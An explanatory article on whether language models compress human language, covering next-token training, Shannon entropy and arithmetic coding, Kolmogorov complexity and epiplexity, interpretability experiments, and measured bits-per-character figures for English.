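# Do language models compress human language, and can their internal representations be read?

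## How a language model is trained and what it would mean to read one

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each thing that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this kind. To train one of these models, its makers run an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a very large body of text well.

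Anyone can inspect all of this for some models. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss institutions ETH Zürich, EPFL and CSCS, comes with its weights, training data and training code, as Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5*. Such openness is fairly rare. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, counted 27 releases that offered little beyond the weights and 14 that also offered substantial access to the code and data. The most capable models are closed altogether. Even with full access, researchers disagree about whether anyone understands the result. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, hold that experts know how such systems work "because we designed and built them". Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, agrees that experts understand the code and the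 mathematics, but not what training has put into the weights.

### Training on the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text vocabulary of Apertus has 131,072 entries. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. These single guesses add up to something larger. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the chain rule of probability:

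P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A program that only predicts the next token therefore also assigns a probability to any whole sentence or book.

Training compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. If "The capital of France is" is followed by "Paris", and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 1/2, the surprise is one bit. If it gave only 1/8, the surprise is three bits. The formula is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true token. The average surprise over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of three bits is a perplexity of eight, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over eight tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole Apertus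 vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens would have a loss of exactly 17 bits.

After each batch of text, gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. The Apertus developers ran this procedure over 15 trillion tokens to train the first generation of the model.

The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train models further before deploying them. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues first continued next-token training with images and audio added. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on examples of the wanted behaviour. Next they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones that pass an automatic check more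 likely. Finally, they trained the model on preferences between answers. Gyges describes the finished chatbot as autocomplete for the things a chatbot would write. That description fits supervised fine-tuning well but reinforcement learning less well, because there the model has no existing text to match. A finding about a base model may not hold for the chatbot built on it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models with their finished versions and reports that the later training stages change how models read out what they represent.

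### Two meanings of "compress"

People who say that a language model compresses language can mean either of two things.

A person can use a language model to compress text. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the model, and the sender wants to transmit a letter. Without the model, each token takes 17 bits to identify, because there are 131,072 possible tokens. With the model, arithmetic coding reduces this to roughly the token's surprise, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes about one bit. The receiver can then recover the letter exactly. This works for any text, including text written after training ended, and how much shorter the message becomes depends only on how well the model predicts the text.

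The other meaning concerns what the weights keep of the training text. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at 17 bits each, take up about 32 terabytes, two thousand times as much. No lossless method can shrink ordinary text by anything close to that factor, so the weights cannot hold all of it word for word. They can hold a lossy record that preserves some passages closely and much of the rest only as regularities that many texts share.

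A model can do well in one sense and badly in the other. A model that had memorised a single novel would encode that novel in almost no bits but might do poorly on the next. Another might encode new text in few bits even though nobody could recover a sentence of its training data. Researchers measure how well a model encodes text in bits per text, and they test how much training data it stores by trying to recover that text from the model.

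Neither kind of compression makes a model readable. Understanding something often means finding a shorter description of it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file is also a shorter description of a document, and that zipping a document does not obviously help anyone understand it.

### Inside a transformer

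Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A trained transformer uses the same weights for every text, but the numbers it computes with them, called activations, are new for each text. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) illustrates the difference with the basketball player Michael Jordan. The link between Jordan and basketball is always stored in the weights, but it appears in the activations only when the model processes a relevant text. Beckmann's example, the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays", is short enough to follow through the whole network.

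We treat each word as one token here. The model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token in a table. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers. The list, as the layers update it, is called the token's residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to its numbers, so later layers still have access to much of what earlier ones wrote. At the start, the stream for "Jordan" holds only what the token suggests by itself, so "Jordan" could still mean the country.

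A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads. For each token, a head scores the relevance of that token and all the tokens before it, but none after it. The head turns the scores into shares that sum to one, combines transformed copies of those tokens' streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the example, a head at "Jordan" gives a large share to "Michael", which adds information about the first name to the stream for "Jordan".

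The second part, the feed-forward or MLP layer, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get one input for each neuron, and a non-linear function then suppresses the weak ones. Every active neuron adds a fixed list of its own to the stream, in proportion to its activation. Ferrando and colleagues write the result as a sum:

MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

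where n₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ the list of weights that this neuron adds. In Beckmann's example one neuron becomes active only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present in the stream, and what it adds stands for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

But the model has to make its prediction from the last token, "plays", so in a later layer another head copies the basketball information there from "Jordan". After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's stream by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "basketball" gets a high probability. To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

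Beckmann presents this as an idealised case, and the single neuron for Michael Jordan is a simplification. In real networks a feature, meaning a property of the input, more often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which involves many neurons at once. There is better evidence that information moves from one token to another. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested this on four open models with prompts such as "The capital of France is", using patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Agarwal took activations from a prompt about a different country (or, in other sets of prompts, a different verb or noun) and checked whether the answer changed to match. In early layers it did so in 90 to 100% of cases when Agarwal patched the country's token, and in about 2% when Agarwal patched the last token. In late layers the figures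 were 2 to 4% for the country's token and 88 to 97% for the last token. In Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the switch came at around layer 20. Information about the kind of question, capital or language, had reached the last token about ten layers earlier. The experiment shows at which layers the transfer happens but doesn't identify the heads that perform it, and the prompts were all simple fill-in-the-blank sentences.

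### Goal, algorithm and implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed sorting explanations of any information-processing system into levels. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* described an early version with four levels. The version in common use has three: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation.

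A chess program shows why the middle level needs separate attention. Its goal is to pick good moves, and its implementation is machine code on a processor. Between the two is its method for choosing a move. One program might look up the position in a large store of memorised games, while another might search ahead through possible moves and replies and score the resulting boards. Both could play the same moves for a long time in a familiar opening. But an opponent can beat the first by steering into a position that nobody has played before, and can beat the second, if it searches three moves deep, with a trap that takes effect on the fourth. The opponent can't choose between these plans just from knowing that the program plays chess, and could work out which to use from the machine code only with a good deal of effort.

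For a base model, the training objective defines the goal, though the goal takes longer to state after reinforcement learning. The matrix multiplications described above belong to the implementation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers know essentially everything there is to know formally about it. No engineer specified the algorithm. Gradient descent lowers the loss by whatever means the weights allow, and memorising, applying a rule and mixing the two can all lower it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation may have to use both. For example, a neuron that responds to "Michael Jordan" is part of the implementation and also a step in the algorithm.

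### Three standards of legibility

A network is readable to the extent that a person can predict what it will do by reading a description of it. Researchers who call a model readable or unreadable often have different ideas of how much the description has to cover.

The least demanding standard for reading a model is that we can label its parts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers held the feature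 at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." We can therefore predict from the label when the feature will be active and roughly what will happen if someone raises its value, but not how the rest of the network uses the feature when no one intervenes.

The next standard is an explained task, which means an account of the steps by which a network gets from a certain kind of input to its answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave a further-trained version of Gemma-3-4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which does not name the state. With a lens, a method that translates activations into words, they could read "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 onwards. To test whether the model used this information to reach its answer, they replaced the Texas component of the activations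 with a California one at layer 21. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 92%, to "Sacramento", with 89%. In 40 swaps of this kind among American cities, the model gave the new state's capital 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the model first finds the state and then its capital, at least on the 25 of 46 questions it originally answered correctly. It does not explain how the weights get from Dallas to Texas.

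The most demanding standard is a program that can replace the whole network. For a small network that only adds two numbers between 0 and 99, a table of all 10,000 sums would reproduce every answer. The table would also be the right explanation if the network had memorised the sums, but not if it calculates them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps also match the activations layer by layer. Asking a model how it works is not enough, because its answer may not match its computation. According to Gyges, the best current account of how large language models add is that they place numbers on a circle or helix and rotate them, yet a model that has just added two numbers this way will describe carrying digits when asked for its method.

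## Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

The mathematics connecting prediction with compression is decades older than language models. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated written English as a random source that emits symbols one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. To show how closely such a source can imitate English, Shannon built small language models by hand. He took a word from a book, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, copied the word after it, and repeated the procedure with that new word. One result included the words "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

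Shannon measured the uncertainty of a source by its entropy, the average surprise of its symbols when the true probabilities are known. He proved that no lossless code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy, and that suitable codes can come arbitrarily close to it.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and supplied the correct letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Shannon replaced each of these with a dash, which left 40 letters. The whole passage can be recovered from this reduced text, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses, and each dash would confirm that a guess was right. Two copies of a language model would also make the same guesses, as long as both computers do the arithmetic in exactly the same way. In another version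 of the game, people kept guessing until they were right. Shannon used their results to estimate the entropy of ordinary literary English at about one bit per letter, compared with about 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

### The cost of a wrong model

A coin shows what happens when the predictor's probabilities are wrong. Suppose it lands heads three times in four. Its entropy is

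0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂(4) = 0.811 bits per flip.

A coin that lands heads three quarters of the time has an entropy of about 0.811 bits per flip. A model that gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each has a surprise of exactly one bit on every flip, so its cross-entropy loss is 1 bit per flip. A better model could remove the extra 0.189 bits.

The same split works for any source. If p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the model's, then log₂(1/q) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q). Averaging both sides over what the source really produces gives

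cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence.

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so lowering the expected loss always brings the model closer to the distribution the text came from.

For a language model, that distribution is something like "a random document from the collection we trained on", which reflects human language use only as far as the collection does. Since nobody knows the true entropy of such a collection, we can't tell from a loss figure how much of the loss a better model could remove. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit per flip whether the coin is fair or biased, but a better model is possible only for the biased coin.

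### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to turn text into a compressed file. Shannon's 1948 proof already contained the main idea, which was to list all possible messages, add up the probabilities of those listed before the message being encoded, and use the leading binary digits of that sum as its code. The modern method works one token at a time, so it doesn't need the full list.

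The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides the interval among all possible next tokens in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to its probability, and keeps the share of the token that actually comes next. It then divides that smaller interval in the same way. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, and their shares lie at the positions shown in the table.

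| Token | Probability | Share it occupies | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | upper half | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | second quarter | 5/8 to 3/4 | 1/8 |
| Third | 1/2 | lower half | 5/8 to 11/16 | 1/16 |

In binary, 5/8 is 0.1010 and 11/16 is 0.1011. Every number that begins 0.1010 therefore lies in the final interval, so the encoder can send the four bits 1010. The receiver, who has the same model, divides the interval from 0 to 1 in the same way and finds that 0.1010 falls in the first token's share. The receiver then uses that token to make the next division, and repeats the process until the text is complete.

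The width of the final interval is the product of the token probabilities, which by the chain rule is the probability of the whole text. The code length is log₂ of 1 over that width, so the surprises of the tokens add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. Most intervals don't line up with binary fractions this neatly, but the mismatch adds at most two bits to the code for the entire text, which hardly matters for a long document.

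A better predictor gives a shorter code. If another model had given the second token a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, the final width would have been 1/8 and the code three bits long. If a model gave each of the three tokens a probability of 0.9, the total surprise would be less than half a bit. Averaged over many texts, the code length is the cross-entropy, apart from the small overhead. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) concludes that training a model on next-token prediction already trains it to compress as well as possible.

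### From a compressor back to a predictor

Delétang and colleagues also describe the reverse, getting predictions from any compressor, even gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Their method compresses the text so far, then compresses it again with each possible next symbol added. Symbols that lengthen the file less get more probability, with each extra bit halving it.

In practice, predictors made this way are much weaker than language models, partly because of rounding. A file has a whole number of bits, so the probabilities of two symbols can only have ratios such as 1:1, 2:1 or 4:1. If a source emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the best available ratio is 2:1, which wastes 0.014 bits per symbol. This loss is small, but it adds up over a long text.

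Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, found a conversion without this problem, and a condition under which it works. They call a compressor monotone if it preserves order: when one text comes before another alphabetically, its code also comes before the other's. They proved two things about programs that run in a reasonable time (polynomial time, in the technical sense):

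- Any next-token predictor can be turned into a monotone compressor whose average code is at most 2 bits longer than the predictor's loss over the whole text.
- Any monotone compressor can be turned into a next-token predictor whose average loss is no greater than the compressor's average code length.

Arithmetic coding proves that a predictor can be turned into a compressor. It assigns each text an interval between 0 and 1. The intervals are in alphabetical order, so the codes are too.

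The proof in the other direction begins by feeding random bits to the decompressor. Flip a coin until the flips spell a valid code, then decode it. If the code for some text is L bits long, that text comes out with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, the chance that the first L flips match its code. Random decoding thus defines a probability for every text, and under it the surprise of a text is never more than its code length. (If no valid code turns up, the procedure returns a neighbouring text.)

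A monotone compressor preserves alphabetical order, which lets us extract next-token probabilities from it. All texts that begin with "the cat" are next to each other in that order, so the sequences of coin flips that decode to them form one unbroken block. A binary search finds both ends of the block after a modest number of trial decodings. The block's share of all possible sequences is the probability of "the cat". Dividing the probability of "the cat sat", found the same way, by the probability of "the cat" gives the probability that "sat" comes next. If the compressor scrambled the order, the relevant sequences could be anywhere among an astronomical number of others, and this search would fail.

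Whether a cleverer method could get around the scrambling depends on whether one-way functions exist, which is an open problem in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, though a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. A one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips.

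Mazor and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator to construct a source that is easy to compress but hard to predict. Each of its texts consists of 2n pseudorandom bits followed by the n-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can store only the seed, since the decompressor can compute the rest, and this takes n bits, exactly the entropy of the source. A program that predicts from left to right encounters the pseudorandom bits before the seed, so for large n its loss is at least about 2n bits. If the seed came first, a predictor could calculate the bits that follow.

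They also proved the converse. "Infinitely-often" one-way functions are a weaker kind that need only be hard to reverse for infinitely many input lengths. If even these do not exist, any good compressor can be turned into a predictor that is nearly as good. Order preservation is therefore necessary exactly when these weaker functions exist.

Every language model can be turned into a compressor. The converse holds for compressors that preserve order. Mazor and colleagues suggest that this restriction explains why predictors built from ordinary compressors do badly. For English, it is at most part of the explanation, because their hard-to-predict source is a cryptographic construction that looks nothing like ordinary prose. We would expect gzip to predict worse than a large transformer anyway, because it is a far simpler program.

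### The shortest program

Entropy is defined for a source, not for a single string. Shannon noticed this difficulty with the digits of π. A machine that prints them has zero entropy because its output is fully determined, but an engineer who has to transmit the digits may find it practical to treat them as random.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an individual string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. The first million digits of π have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can compute them. Switching between two programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a text that compresses well is highly unusual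 among strings of its length.

The Solomonoff predictor is the counterpart of this ideal compressor for prediction. It combines the forecasts of every possible prediction program, halving a program's weight for each additional bit in its length. Delétang and colleagues state the guarantee that any text's total surprise under the Solomonoff predictor exceeds its total surprise under any other program by at most that program's length in bits. If a 10,000-bit program predicts English very well, the Solomonoff predictor's total will be at most 10,000 bits higher, however long the text is.

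However, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because finding the shortest program for a string would require knowing which shorter candidates will never finish. The definition also ignores running time, so the shortest program might take longer than the age of the universe to run. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) consider Kolmogorov complexity philosophically relevant but inadequate by itself as a foundation for a theory of efficient learning.

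### Charging for the model

Arithmetic coding assumes that the receiver already has the model. If the sender has to supply it, its size counts as well. A two-part code adds the two costs:

description length = bits to state the model + bits to encode the data with it.

If it takes 10 bits to state that the biased coin lands heads with probability 3/4, then describing the model and 1,000 flips takes about 821 bits in total. A model that assumes a fair coin doesn't need those 10 bits, but it takes 1,000 bits to encode the flips. For only 20 flips, the totals are about 26 bits for the biased model and 20 for the fair one, so the more accurate model gives a longer description. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the model with the smallest total. This penalises memorising, because if a program predicts a novel perfectly by storing it, the stored novel still counts towards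 the total.

A large language model's weights can take up far more space than the text being compressed. The smaller Apertus model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, so sending them along with a single gigabyte of compressed text would save no space. For this reason, Delétang and colleagues report compression rates both with and without the weights. If the Apertus model were used to compress its whole training text, its weights would add little to the total size.

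The sender can also avoid transmitting the weights by using prequential coding, in which sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of text with its network, both sides train on that piece, and the sender encodes the next one with the slightly improved network. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training plus the length of the small program that runs the procedure.

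### Structure and noise for a limited observer

A two-part code separates what a model has learned about the data from what it still finds unpredictable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a measure of how much there is to learn. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and among these pick the program P that minimises the two-part code:

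length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

Here X is the data and P(X) is the probability the program gives it. The length of the program that minimizes the sum is the data's epiplexity, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can extract to shorten the total description, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains noise to that observer.

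Random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that treats all strings as equally likely does as well as any other. An endless repetition of 01 has little of either. A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. If it stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, its output has at most 256 bits of entropy and low Kolmogorov complexity, but no fast program can exploit this. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, as truly random bits do.

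They also tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 iterations of a rule. With rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, the loss quickly fell as far as it could, and the measured epiplexity and entropy were both low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and there was no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates a lot of learnable structure. The programs for the three rules are almost identical in length, so Kolmogorov complexity would barely distinguish between them.

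The order of the data can also affect how much a model learns. In Shannon's theory, predicting a text backwards is exactly as hard as predicting it forwards, and his human guessers did only slightly worse in reverse. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but recovering the moves from the position is hard. With enough computation, the harder order gave both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, so a higher loss can accompany more learning.

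Their account also implies that a language model might predict human writing using regularities that play no part in how people write. Something similar can happen in Conway's Game of Life, where a few simple rules govern a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computation would just run the rules. One with less might do better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as the small patterns called gliders that travel across the grid, which are not part of the rules.

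Epiplexity is hard to measure because nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training has put into them. The simple estimate, which they acknowledge is a heuristic, is the area between the loss curve and its final level. A loss that falls far over a long period indicates that the network has learned a lot. A stricter method trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to specify that text. This method is typically two to ten times slower, and its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

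The result is a number of bits, which does not show what the structure is or guarantee that it helps with any particular task, as Finzi and colleagues point out. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) used an approximation of epiplexity as a training objective and found that a criterion for extracting structure does not necessarily make the structure useful.

### What equal loss leaves open

Everything so far concerns how well a model predicts text from a given source. Two models can do this equally well but differ in what they do with other text and in how they work.

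Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small transformers on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the models prompts such as abaa, which break the second rule and so never occur in the training source. A model can still follow the first rule by continuing with bb. The ordinary models followed the first rule in 43.7% of cases on average. Other models, given extra training on either helpful or misleading examples of this kind, reached the same minimal test loss but completed the prompts very differently. The loss did not reflect this difference because a prompt with zero probability contributes nothing to it.

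Hardly any prompt is impossible in real text, but rare prompts affect the average loss almost as little as impossible ones would. Suppose that one kind of prompt occurs once in a billion tokens and that a model needs 20 extra bits there because it predicts badly. This adds 0.00000002 bits to the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this type about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For a theoretical source whose ideal predictor has this ability, they constructed predictors that lack it but have arbitrarily small KL divergence from the source.

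A model's output probabilities also don't fully determine its internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study the last step of a model, in which it compares its final list of numbers for a text with a fixed list for each token in the vocabulary. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs, and their lists are varied enough to use every available dimension, then the final lists of one are a linear transformation of the other's, with the same arrangement but possibly rotated or stretched.

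If two models' predictions are only nearly equal, their internal representations can still be very different. Nielsen and colleagues construct a pair of models in which each token has its own direction, and the final list for a text points closest to the direction of the correct token. In the second model, they shuffle the directions among the tokens and move the final lists to match. As they lengthen the token lists, both models become almost certain of the correct answer and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero, but no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) describes a related pair with identical final lists and a KL divergence of about 0.002, but dissimilar token lists.

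Even the exact result covers only the last step. Earlier layers could produce the same final list in different ways, just as a stored table and a calculation can give the same sums.

These constructions prove what is possible, but trained networks may have more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues found mixed evidence. Some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, performed about equally well but had clearly dissimilar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks learned more similar representations than narrow ones, so the way large networks learn may restrict their representations more than the loss alone does.

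## How well language models compress text and what this says about ability

Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter came from people guessing successive letters in printed passages. A language model can do the same task over millions of characters, and because it assigns a probability to every token, we can calculate its average surprisal (negative log probability) directly. Models split text into tokens differently, so researchers usually divide the total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes, which are nearly equal for English.

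A model's loss is never lower than the entropy of the text, so each result is only an upper limit on that entropy, which could be much lower.

### How many bits a character of English takes

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King refined Shannon's game by having people bet on the next letter, which shows how confident they are as well as which letter they think most likely. Suppose the game pays 27 to 1, and a player divides all their money among the 26 letters and the space. If they put half of it on the right letter, they now have 13.5 times as much. Over a long passage, log₂ of the player's money grows by 4.75 bits per letter minus their average surprise, so the average surprise can be calculated from the final sum. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives Cover and King's estimate as 1.3 bits per character.

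Valmeekam and colleagues then replaced the human player with LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023. On a million tokens of Wikipedia text, reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, it needed 0.71 bits per character, while the best conventional compressor they cite needed 1.2. Meta had probably trained the model on the same articles, so the researchers also tested it on a book that Project Gutenberg released in May 2023, for which it needed 0.85. The model may have been trained on that book too, since Project Gutenberg mostly publishes old books and other copies could have been online for years.

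| Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| People guessing | Literary English | about 1 |
| People betting | Printed English | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | Wikipedia | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-7B | Book released in May 2023 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Stories from Reddit | about 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mixed collection (the Pile) | 0.54 per byte |

*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) gives the lowest figure in the table and also cites 0.55 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. We shouldn't read either figure as the entropy of English prose. The Pile contains a lot of computer code, and it has been public since 2020, so both models may have trained on parts of it.

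The Reddit figure comes from *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026), which measured 3.7 bits per token on 925 stories. A token covers three or four characters. Llama-3.3-70B is ten times the size of LLaMA-7B but has a higher figure, so the choice of text seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain the 3.7 bits per token they had measured. They had a language model split each story into at most four coherent chunks, then split each chunk again, down to single tokens. The chunk sizes looked much like those from a random splitting process, whose entropy they calculated to be about 3.6 bits per token. The best-fitting number of chunks was two or three for children's stories and six for modern poetry, so the theory correctly predicts that poetry is harder to compress. The agreement between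 the two entropy figures is striking because they chose the number of chunks to fit the chunk sizes, not the entropy. Still, a tree of chunk sizes contains no words, so the match doesn't show that the tree and the text contain the same information.

English may have no single entropy per character. Shannon thought that extra context stopped helping prediction after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four open models of 1 to 8 billion weights. On ordinary web pages, the average surprise was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. This is consistent with Hilberg's old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, although the decline is much slower than his formula predicts. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia,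 and their average surprise did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether such differences come from the genres themselves or from how much of each genre the models were trained on.

Part of the decline comes from tokens that become almost certain once the model has read enough of the text. Scheibner and colleagues also followed one model through its training. It nearly reached its final performance on short contexts early on, but learned to use distant text much more slowly.

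### Text models on images and sound

A model could reach these figures by learning something particular to language, or by being good at finding patterns in general. Delétang and colleagues tested this by compressing a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla 70B, which Google DeepMind had trained on websites, books and computer code. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and the models had to compress each piece without seeing the others. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, leaving out the size of the model. (The conventional programs could use the whole file.)

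| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on photographs and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract gives it even better figures, 43.4% and 16.4%. Delétang and colleagues think it is possible but unlikely that websites in the training data contained images or audio written out as text. They attribute the results to in-context learning, in which the model's weights stay fixed but it picks up patterns from the start of each piece and uses them to predict the rest.

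The small transformer, with 3.2 million weights, more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. This can happen because arithmetic coding uses many bits to encode a byte that the model considered very unlikely. If the model gives the true next byte a probability of 1/65,536, that byte takes 16 bits instead of its original 8. So training a transformer on text doesn't automatically make it a general compressor. The small one fitted Wikipedia closely but couldn't compress the photographs or speech, while Chinchilla, with far more weights and far more varied training data, could adapt.

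Chinchilla's advantage disappears if its weights count towards the compressed file. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, which makes the compressed file 140 times the size of the original Wikipedia text. LZMA2, the conventional compression method used in 7-Zip, reduces the same text to 23% of its size. If these rates held for larger collections, Chinchilla would compress better than LZMA2 above about 950 gigabytes of text, even with its weights included. The small transformer already does so on the Wikipedia text, reducing it to 17.7% with weights included, although it was trained on a tenth of that text.

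Running the model also costs money. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues calculated in *Waiting to Decompress* that someone who compresses Wikipedia text with a language model would have to store it for 120 years before the savings on storage covered the extra computing cost over conventional methods. Delétang and colleagues use compression to measure how well a model predicts, so neither this cost nor the model's size matters much for their purpose. Both matter to anyone who takes "compression" to mean that the model is a short description of the data, which it isn't for any collection that fits on a laptop.

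### Languages that people could not learn

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued that language models are irrelevant to the study of human language because they would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. An impossible language has rules found in no human language, and children presumably could not acquire it in the normal way. For example, no human language would have a rule that puts a word's ending exactly four words later, because grammatical rules depend on phrases rather than on the number of words.

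Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered an English corpus and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. They shuffled the words of every sentence in some versions, reversed part or all of each sentence in others, and moved a marker on the verb to a fixed distance after it in others. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently. Randomly shuffled sentences gave by far the highest perplexity, while moving the verb marker made only a small difference.

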